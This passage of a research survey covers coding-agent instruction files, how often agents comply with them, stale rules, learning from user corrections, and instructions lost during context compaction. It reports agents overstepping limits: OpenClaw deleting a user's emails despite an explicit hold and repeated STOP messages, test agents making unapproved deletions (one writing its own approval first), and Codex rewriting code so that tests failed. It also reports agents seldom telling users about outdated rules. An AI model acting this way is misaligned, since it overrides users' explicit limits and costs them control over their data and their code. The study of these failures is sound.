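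*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies with better results. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compared an agent's work on 124 proposed code changes with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell 29%, from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds, and the median amount of text the agent produced fell 17%. In the other study, Shepard and Albrecht repeatedly refined project files by testing them on artificial bugs, and agents with the refined files solved more tasks.

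The savings in the 124 code changes are hard to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that the efficiency study did not control for how the agent received the file. That study's tasks were also short, and a few very expensive runs seem to account for much of the reduction in average output. Shepard and Albrecht's result suggests that a file's quality matters more than having one, which would also explain why developers' files did better than generated ones.

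### Whether agents follow the files

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether Claude Code followed a simple instruction in the project file to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, no function had this comment. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and checked 16,050 functions.

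McMillan varied the file's length, the position of the instruction, the number of project files, and whether another file contradicted the instruction. None of these made a detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. It was 64.1% with a contradictory instruction and 63.7% without one. The evidence is weaker for position and number of files, where a difference of up to about 6 points could have gone undetected.

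Anthropic recommends keeping project files under 200 lines because it says agents follow longer files less reliably. McMillan's results do not support this for a simple comment, but a long file might still cause trouble if many of its rules affected the same decision.

The task made a much bigger difference. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

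Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each function had 5.6% lower odds of including the comment than the one before it. Odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of non-compliance, so an agent that starts at 80% compliance has odds of 4. Ten functions later, its odds would be 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25, or about 69% compliance.

The decline was less regular than this. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan had not planned to test for the pattern and noticed it while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. Each session consisted of a single request, so the result is more relevant to long pieces of work than to long conversations. The decline fits with Bui's report of agents that stopped running tests after 20 tool calls.

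*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of project files from real projects with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. A model wrote a script to check each instruction whose effects should be visible in a commit. Of these instructions, 2,053 had a working script and at least one commit to which they applied.

On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits. Few instructions were near that average, however. Agents followed 54.4% of them every time and 37.3% never. These are the averages for the types with at least 40 instructions:

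| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

When Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with few relevant commits, only the difference in compliance between instructions about implementation details and those about testing remained significant. GitHub Copilot's agent complied more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), but its lead over Codex was no longer significant after the same exclusion.

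The scripts were often wrong. Voria and colleagues checked 94 by hand and found that 71% did what the instruction required. A common fault was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which can make an obedient agent appear disobedient. Many scripts also counted commits with nothing relevant in them as compliant, which makes agents appear more obedient than they were. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their score had to be 0% or 100%. The 59.8% figure is therefore rough, and it excludes instructions such as "run the linter", which leave no trace in the saved code.

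### Files that no longer match the code

Across 3,346 projects, Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements in project files about where files and folders are. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs. When code moved, developers corrected 61% of the statements that had become outdated, mostly in the same commit.

A low error rate per statement can still leave many projects with at least one error. The projects averaged about 12 such statements each, so if errors occurred independently, 1 − 0.978¹² ≈ 23% of projects would have at least one. Treude and Baltes, whose study Ghimire and Damian cite, ran an automatic checker on 356 projects and found possible outdated references in 23.0%. The figures match so closely partly by luck, since the checker looked for a different kind of reference, but both suggest that outdated lines are common.

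An agent can often discover that a path is wrong when a command using it fails. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied this with three outdated lines from real project files. In 732 runs, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with the line outdated, corrected or removed.

| Outdated line | Runs in which the agent used the old path |
|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 |
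| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 |
| Location of some code | 0 of 84 |

The outdated location did no harm because fixing the bugs never required the file it named. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. They used an old path in 133 runs and then found the right one in 130 of those, typically within two more tool calls.

But agents told the user about the outdated line in only 21 of those 133 runs. They never suggested correcting it, and no agent edited a project file in any of the 732 runs. Users had asked only about bugs, so it was reasonable not to edit the file, but the agents should still have reported the outdated line, because the next session will start with it and the user still won't know.

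The harness recorded some of these failures as successes. The outdated command ran no tests because the old test folder no longer existed, but agents had added a step to shorten the command's output, and that step made the command register as successful. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix tested nothing. Deleting the outdated command did not reduce Sonnet's tool calls, which stayed at 7.8 per run, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct.

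An outdated convention is harder to notice than a wrong path, because code that follows it may still run normally. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file and the existing code used opposite conventions, such as printing messages versus writing them to a log. Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

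Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file, while Codex mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), agents followed the written standard in the project file over the code in all 39 trials, even when the standard required the worse practice. Xu and Wu explain this by how the model receives each source. The harness presents the project file as an instruction, but the model receives the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text on a web page can't take control of an agent.

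Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal file telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex no longer rewrote existing code, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run.

In these projects the file was always the outdated source, so following the code was right. In other projects, the same sentence could make an agent ignore a correct rule that older code breaks. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) when developers wrote them down, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Such rules often describe the structure a team wants rather than the one it has. One of their examples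 is "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it." The current code presumably still uses moment, so an agent that copied the code would add to the work of replacing it.

### Why the files keep growing

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its lifetime. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% were removed in wholesale rewrites, after which the files began growing again.

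Adding a line to a project file is easy, and Anthropic advises users to add one when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. This makes the file one place to keep rules learned from corrections. Deleting a line safely is harder, because a developer has to know why it was written or, if nobody remembers, test what happens without it.

Testing one line at a time is not enough, because two lines may prevent the same mistake. Deleting either one then seems harmless, but deleting both brings the mistake back. A complete check would have to test every combination of instructions. A file with *n* instructions has 2ⁿ combinations, or about 550 billion for the median file in Chakrabarti's data, which has 39 instructions.

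Chakrabarti found that older lines disappeared more slowly than new ones, though they should disappear faster if developers mainly deleted lines that had gone out of date. Developers were also 1.33 times as likely to delete their own instructions as other people's. Both findings fit the idea that lines survive because people forget the reasons for them, but neither proves it.

In an experiment, models maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds while trying to satisfy hidden requirements. Without comments, the sets ended up 211.3% larger than a reference set. When the models recorded the reason for each instruction in a comment, the sets ended up 1.4% larger. Both kinds of set satisfied 44.0% of the requirements.

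Developers can already record reasons in a Claude Code project file as HTML comments, a kind of hidden note. Claude Code removes these comments before it loads the file, so they take up no space in the context window, but anyone who opens the file to edit it can still read them.

### A conflict over cents

Suppose the billing project's file still has the line "all amounts are in cents", but the charge code now stores $12.50 as 12.50 instead of 1250. The agent has just changed how charges are rounded, and the developer writes, "same for refunds". The agent has to choose a unit for the refund code.

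If the team deliberately switched to decimals, the agent should follow the code and use decimals. "Same" refers to the charge code, which the developer has just approved, and the refund code has to work with it. If the refund code passes 1250 to a function that expects decimals, the customer could receive $1,250 instead of $12.50. The agent should also point out in its reply that the line about cents is outdated and offer to correct it.

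The AGENTS.md website's general rule for conflicts with the user is that "explicit user chat prompts override everything" (quoted in a September 2026 guide by Augment Code). That rule doesn't decide this case because the developer's message is not explicit about units. The developer may never have read the line about cents, and so may not realise there is a conflict.

There is also a good case for using cents. Computers usually store decimals as approximations, so in many programming languages 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. A team may have chosen whole cents to avoid such errors and be converting old code gradually. The decimals in the charge code would then predate that choice, as in the projects where Ghimire and Damian found rules already broken, and writing new refund code in decimals would make the conversion take longer.

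The agent may even have introduced the decimals itself while changing the rounding, in which case following the code would repeat its mistake. The developer was happy with the result, but that is weak evidence that they noticed the unit, let alone that the team had stopped using cents.

The project's history can often show which explanation is right. If a developer converted the whole billing system to decimals after somebody wrote the line about cents, the agent should follow the code. If the decimals appear only in the agent's edits from this session, it should follow the file and tell the developer that the charge code needs correcting too. If half the billing code uses cents, half uses decimals, and the history doesn't show which is right, the agent should ask, because a wrong guess affects customers' money.

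Current agents are inconsistent here. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, agents followed the document in every conflict, including one between cents and decimals. Xu and Wu found that money was one of only two kinds of convention on which Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices. Developers can avoid the problem by recording the state of the change in the file, for example, "New code uses cents. Older code still has decimals, and we are converting it."

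## What a user's correction settles for later work

A project file contains written rules, but a correction usually gives the agent only one case. When the developer in the billing session wrote "no, keep the old names" at turn 20, the agent could tell that it should restore the names it had just changed. The developer gave no rule for other names, so the agent had to treat the correction as evidence of one and infer how far it extended.

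### Possible scopes of one correction

| Possible scope | Evidence for it | Cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The functions just renamed | The developer gives a reason specific to them, such as a colleague's unfinished work on the same code | The agent renames something else, and the developer has to object again |
| The file | Other programs rely on this file | The agent leaves poor names in the file, or changes names elsewhere that other programs also use |
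| The project | The developer has objected to renaming in several files | Confusing names stay in code that the developer wanted cleaned up |
| Every project | The developer says "always", or has made the same correction in unrelated projects | Months later, the agent keeps old names in a project where the user wants new ones |

The right scope may also include functions in several files. If the developer objected because outside programs call those functions, the rule covers every function with outside callers, in any file. The reason for a correction is therefore a better guide to its scope than the wording, and the agent can sometimes find that reason by searching the code.

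A correction also applies to some kinds of request and not others. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants only code, with no explanation, in reply to specific Python coding questions. A request to write a queue in Python is in scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. The paper calls "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" near-scope, because it resembles the requests the feedback covers but should still get a normal answer. If the correction is "keep the old names", a request to name a new refund function is near-scope.

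When Stephan and colleagues added feedback only to the prompt, models applied it too widely. Training on examples of all three kinds reduced this by 30%. The models are old, but an agent is still most likely to misjudge a correction in near-scope cases.

A repeated correction is good evidence that the user meant it to apply more widely. Suppose the agent assigns a 40% probability to the developer wanting no existing function in the project renamed, and 60% to the objection being only about those few functions. It then renames a function in another file, and the developer objects again. If a developer with the project-wide rule would object 90% of the time, and one without it 20% of the time, the probability of the project-wide rule rises to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%.

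If the developer says nothing about the second rename, the products are 0.04 and 0.48, and the probability falls to about 8%. But that assumes the developer saw the change. If they notice half of what the agent does, it falls only to 29%.

The agent shouldn't rename things to find out how far the correction applies, since every test is another unwanted change. It can leave existing names alone throughout the project for the rest of the session, because a poor name does little harm and the developer can ask for a better one. It needs stronger evidence before it writes a permanent note, which can affect work long after the developer has forgotten the correction. *The Memory Trap* (2026) documents that agents' notes can also be broader than what the user said.

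### How often users correct agents

SWE-chat is the best available source on how common corrections are. Baumann and colleagues collect its sessions from developers who install a logging tool made by Entire.io and share the logs publicly. The September 2026 data come from 589 users and more than 700 projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and, in 45.7%, pushed back after it had finished.

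Pushback includes three kinds of message. In a correction, the user redirects the agent or supplies something it missed. In a rejection, the user refuses the work without saying what to do instead, as in "undo that". In a failure report, the user says that something doesn't work, as in "it's still crashing". Failure reports seldom imply a lasting rule, so the share of turns from which an agent could learn such a rule is well below 45.7%.

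A model also sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects details precisely. Users who changed their goal accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others. Corrections from users with a stable goal are more likely to reflect standing preferences, so they are more useful for later work than changes of plan.

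These users are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Sessions whose work the user abandoned completely are probably missing, because the tool saves logs only when the user commits code. The labels are also unreliable. In a test on 100 messages, the model that labelled pushback agreed with human experts 67% of the time on the kind of message and 79% on whether it was pushback. If all its errors went in one direction, the true share of pushback could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

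Agents rarely fix their mistakes until a developer objects. In their study of developers' objections, Tang and colleagues found that 91.49% of visible fixes came after the developer pushed back, while agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. A session was also more likely to have a problem if the previous session on the same project had one (51.9%) than if it didn't (33.6%). We would expect this pattern if agents didn't learn from corrections, but a difficult project would also produce it.

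### Old corrections in new tasks

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow corrections from earlier work. They extracted 142 records of one user's corrections from 32 transcripts of sessions with coding agents, each about a million tokens long. They turned 19 of these records into new tasks and removed the user's preference from the wording. The tasks contained 29 checks, such as whether the agent deleted its temporary files before finishing. They excluded the 19 test cases from the memory store and the rules that the agent received in some conditions.

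| What the agent had | Average compliance of six models |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with a defined scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

Agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks without any rules. Showing them all the rules gained about a third of the remaining 68.4 points, and using checked rules gained just over half. Removing irrelevant rules didn't help, so having too many rules to read was not the agents' main problem.

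An agent can have a preference available and still violate it, which Zhou and colleagues call the access–compliance gap. In some runs, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then did not apply it in the finished work. In others, it recognised the preference but treated it as less important than completing the task.

The best condition changed both the form of the rules and whether anything checked them, so this test can't show which change mattered more. Zhou and colleagues also took all the preferences from one user to avoid differences between people, but another user's preferences might be much easier or harder to follow.

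### From a correction to a checked rule

TellOnce is also the name of the system that Zhou and colleagues built to close the gap. It works alongside the agent and leaves the agent's model unchanged. It turns a correction into a checked rule in seven steps:

1. *Detect a correction.* A model reads the user's latest message on its own and flags anything that might be a lasting correction.
2. *Interpret it.* The model reads roughly the last 10,000 characters of the session to work out what the user rejected, what is still acceptable and what rule might follow. It has to support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user.
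3. *Decide whether it lasts and where it applies.* "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, so TellOnce stores nothing. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a project rule at once. If the scope remains unclear after a search of the session, TellOnce creates no rule.
4. *Compare it with existing rules.* TellOnce can keep, revise or replace an old rule, or add a new one. It drops a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.
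5. *Write a check.* A short program can check something simple, such as a word limit. For anything that takes judgement, TellOnce writes instructions for a model to do the checking. If it can't produce a reliable check, it keeps a clear rule as advice and leaves an ambiguous one inactive.
6. *Test the check.* TellOnce generates three to nine example cases, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check goes into use only if the labels agree and it gets every case right.
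7. *Apply it.* With each new message from the user, TellOnce selects the relevant rules and shows them to the agent. It then checks proposed actions, changed files and the draft reply. It can block an action or request up to three revisions.

In one TellOnce example, a user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." One file has a comment explaining that the code retries once because an old proxy closes idle connections. The check passes if the agent rewords the comment but keeps the reason, and fails if it keeps the retry but deletes the reason. If TellOnce has no record of the earlier comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

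If a developer says "no, keep the old names", TellOnce would probably store nothing, because the message doesn't say how widely the correction applies. This avoids creating a permanent rule the developer never wanted, but they may have to repeat the correction.

Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions, made by wording each of 24 preferences in eight ways. TellOnce stored 113 of the 120 lasting instructions, and correctly left out all 48 temporary ones and all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. Because the wording was designed to determine the right answer, the test shows that TellOnce can recognise a scope the user has stated, but not how well it can infer an unstated one, which is harder.

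### Results with simulated users

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system by having simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze each system's memory and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. The ClawArena tasks take place in a workspace whose files change over time, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

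| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | All TellOnce rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
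| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

On ClawArena, the two GPT models gained about as much from having clear rules as from the selection and checking that followed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing from the rule text and improved mainly when TellOnce checked its work. On MemoryArena, most of the improvement came from the rule text alone, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, where PGMem was already close. The agents' scores on the tasks themselves barely changed.

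In a third test, the feedback was about how to solve coding problems, and the gains were smaller. After TellOnce had learned from 60 tasks, the average first-attempt score on 49 new ones rose from 36.4 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they rely on simulated users. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator with five real researchers at 790 points in their sessions. It detected 95% of the moments when a researcher had made a correction, but its own correction expressed the researcher's preference only 67% of the time. Real users may therefore give corrections that are harder to learn from.

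One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the results. An agent with TellOnce could revise its work until GPT-6 Luna found no violation, before GPT-6 Luna graded it. The grader did not see the earlier checks, but it may have missed the same mistakes the checks missed, which would make checking look more effective than it is.

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from developers at Meta that checking helps. It describes a second model that watches a coding agent and sends it guidance when it goes wrong. Before this system was introduced, agents failed to follow instructions, which includes ignoring feedback, in 15.95% of recorded runs. When agents strayed from the user's request and received one intervention, 87.83% recovered, as judged by a model. In a 15-day trial on live work, engineers had to step in significantly less often.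 Wink checks instructions from the current session, so it is only indirect evidence about older corrections.

### Remembering a preference and acting on it

An agent that ignores a preference may have forgotten it, or may remember it and fail to use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) separated these cases in *Know It, Act on It* by testing the same preference twice. For a user with a pollen allergy, the "know" question is "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "act" request might be for a location and packing list for a spring picnic, with no mention of the allergy. A model then judges whether the answer to the "act" request takes the allergy into account more than an answer written without memory of the user.

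Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users. In earlier conversations, the user had stated each preference outright, mentioned it in passing, or only hinted at it. On average across these three cases, even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall.

That average is too pessimistic for corrections, because users normally state them outright. Of the stated preferences it recalled, Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 87.5% of those about health and 77.7% of the neutral ones, such as enjoying tea on quiet mornings. These were also chat requests that needed only one suitable answer, whereas a coding agent may have to follow a preference through hundreds of tool calls.

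### Why access does not bring compliance

A memory system can miss an old correction because it often searches with the words of the new request, which may not resemble those of the correction. For example, "Same for refunds" has no obvious connection to a note about function names.

Feng and colleagues looked for the cause of 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, using Mem0, had recalled a preference but not acted on it. Giving the model the original conversation fixed 30.7% of the cases, so Mem0's search had probably missed that conversation. Stating the preference directly fixed another 53.0%, which suggests that the model had trouble extracting it from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, the model did not act on the preference even when it was stated directly.

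GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but the result fits with TellOnce's, where clear rules helped more than retrieved memories did. A rule such as "Delete temporary files before finishing" states what to do and when, while with a record such as "You left debug files again", the agent has to work out what to do next time.

Bui and McMillan found that clear rules still fail during long tasks. A check helps because it compares the work with the rule when the agent makes a decision, however long ago it read the rule.

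Training may be another cause. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers can easily reward a model for passing tests but have more trouble measuring whether it respected the user's constraints. They found that problems became less frequent overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but violated constraints made up a growing share of them.

Better memory would have prevented few of the problems in the study. The study's model attributed 36.49% of the episodes to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.30% to lost context. The model's labels for causes matched human experts' labels 72% of the time, and it couldn't assign a cause in over a quarter of cases. Lost context may also account for a larger share in very long sessions, where compaction can remove a correction.

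Checks can't close the whole gap either. In a separate test of 31 rules, Zhou and colleagues found that TellOnce couldn't observe enough to check 19 of them reliably, and only eight had a check that passed all its test cases. The share of applicable rules that TellOnce selected also fell as more rules were stored, from 93.3% with 47 rules to 80.0% with 497.

### When a new message conflicts with a stored rule

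Suppose the agent has stored the rule "don't rename existing functions in this project", and the developer writes, "rename calcRef to calculateRefund". The agent should follow the new request for this task and keep the rule afterwards, as it would with a preference stated earlier in a session. Agents using TellOnce are told that the user's current instructions take precedence over learned rules. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also counts it as correct to follow a user's updated preference when an older one is still in memory.

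The user's wording can show whether they want a lasting change. If a user who prefers short answers writes "be detailed this time", TellOnce leaves the preference as it was, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. A plain "be more detailed" could mean either. Treating it as temporary is safer because the user can easily ask again. If the agent overwrites the old preference, it may be lost without the user noticing.

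Many messages don't mention the rule. If the developer writes "clean up the refund code", which could include renaming, they may have left out "except the names" because they have already corrected the agent about that. Treating that omission as permission would defeat the purpose of learning from the correction. The agent should do whatever cleanup it can without renaming anything, and mention any names it would have changed.

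A rule can also stop fitting because the situation has changed. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by varying the situation while keeping a user's preference and request the same. In the billing project, a new version of the programming language might reserve one of the old function names for its own use, so the code no longer runs. The developer presumably didn't mean to keep a name that breaks the program. The agent can rename that function, leave the others alone and report the change.

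An agent has less reason to let a new instruction override a stored rule when the rule protects against haste. If the developer once said "always run the tests before you push" and now writes "quick, push it", the agent can run the tests and then push. If the developer writes "skip the tests and push", the agent should normally comply. But if the push would go to the live server, it should first remind the developer of the rule, in case they have forgotten why they made it.

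On a shared project, the new message asking the agent to tidy the billing code may come from a colleague who never saw the correction at turn 20 and can't be relying on it. If the old names matter to the whole team, the developer should put the rule in the project file.

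## Instructions lost when a conversation is summarised

A rule in the main project file survives compaction because the harness reloads the file, but the ban the developer placed on the live database at turn 3 may exist only in the conversation. If the summary that replaces the conversation omits it, the agent will probably carry on as if the developer had never imposed the ban.

### How compaction works

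Compaction starts when the conversation fills a set share of the context window. Wang and colleagues, who study what happens to side constraints in this process, write the condition as

ℓ(H) ≥ αL,

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the context window, and α is the share that triggers compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put α at 0.90 to 0.95 in most agents. With a window of 1 million tokens, compaction would then start at 900,000 to 950,000 tokens.

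Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe what Codex, Claude Code and similar agents do next:

1. Some harnesses first free up space without a summary. Claude Code shortens large tool outputs, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can delete old ones.
2. The harness sends the conversation to a model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the conversation in the context window. The full record often stays on disk, but the harness no longer sends it to the model.
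4. When the window fills up again, the model summarises the earlier summary together with everything since.

Summarising the full record again for every message would avoid summaries of summaries, but it would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at July 2026 prices, reading an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5 would cost $8 and writing a 100,000-token summary another $5. The writing alone would take about 26 minutes.

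Summarising prompts differ in whether they mention the user's constraints. One in Anthropic's developer documentation calls for anything that would help the model continue the task, such as the task's current state and the next steps, but doesn't mention constraints. The prompt used by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

In Claude Code, the summary covers the user's requests, the files involved, errors and their fixes, and unfinished work, according to Anthropic. It omits full tool outputs and the model's intermediate reasoning. The harness then reloads the main project file, the system prompt and the agent's memory. It also rereads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. Anthropic notes that if a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the harness restores only its path. The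 user sees the message "Conversation compacted" but not the summary, so they can't tell which of their instructions the agent still has.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The instruction ended, "don't action until I tell you to." According to Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), the request had worked well on what she called her toy inbox, but when she moved on to her real one, OpenClaw began deleting emails without asking.

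A screenshot shows Yue trying to stop the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

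Yue's own diagnosis is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She was unsure about part of this. In a later post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files beforehand, but might have missed something. A leftover instruction could also have encouraged the agent to act.

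The diagnosis doesn't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages. If compaction came before the deletions, it can't have removed messages Yue sent during them. The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished its run of commands, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

The agent later apologised and saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. The rule is safer there than in the conversation, as long as the harness reloads the memory after compaction.

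Other mass deletions have different causes. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The developer had asked it to rebuild a mirror copy of a project, and the agent wrote a script to clear the old copy, which contained linked folders that led to files stored elsewhere. The script protected the linked folders themselves but not the folders inside them, so it deleted files from the live project, including its saved history. The account rests on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, but nothing in it suggests a forgotten instruction, so a backup would have helped more than a better summary.

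### A test with 460 emails

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and set compaction to run at 100,000 tokens with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. The agent had a working delete tool, and no later message gave it permission to delete anything.

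Wang and colleagues ran the agent 20 times, stopping when its conversation was compacted into a summary. They then continued from each summary five times, using a different message each time, such as "Keep going", which made 100 sessions.

| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

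In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary left out the constraint. One summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

The difference between 0 and 30 might partly reflect timing, because an agent that is still reading the inbox has less reason to delete anything. Comparing only the sessions after compaction avoids this problem. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the constraint, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. These percentages are less certain than they look, since the 100 sessions share only 20 summaries.

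Restating the constraint cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half but did not prevent all deletions. In one of the remaining failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many constraints survive

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues built an evaluation called CONPACT. They wrote 15 constraints, three for each of their five categories, and inserted each one into 50 long histories from agents using tools, agents doing online research, and ordinary chats. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still there. Retention is the share of cases in which it was. A human annotator checked 50 of the verdicts and agreed with all of them.

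In the results below, the constraint was in the first user message. "General prompt" refers to the one from Anthropic's documentation.

| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
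| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

These 24 results average 17%, which Wang and colleagues report as mean retention, but they vary widely. GPT-5.4 mini's results average 50% and the rest average 6%, even though GPT-5.4 mini summarised longer histories, of 220,000 tokens rather than 100,000. The type of history matters as much as the model, since GPT-5.4 mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept nearly every constraint in the research histories but few in the chats.

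Summaries of longer histories left out a larger share of the instructions. Retention reached about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, but no open model kept more than 36.3% at 100,000 tokens. The summaries were only slightly longer for the longer histories. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for the short histories and 631 for the long ones, so each instruction was much less likely to be included.

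Later instructions survived better than earlier ones, so a ban at turn 3 of a long session is among the most likely to be lost. With the same model and prompt, retention was 36% for a constraint in the first user message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to late constraints being closer to the summarising prompt, which comes at the end. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens supports this explanation. It raised retention to 59% for the first message and 70% for the middle one, but only to 81% for the last, which was already next to the prompt.

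Marking a constraint as important or lasting helped somewhat. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 24% of constraints that had no special introduction, 38% of those that began "This is an important constraint", 36% of those that began "For the rest of this session", and 37% of those with both. Repeating a constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions.

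For six of the constraints, Wang and colleagues let an agent respond freely and checked what it did:

| What the agent had | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Summary of a history with the constraint | 31.8% |
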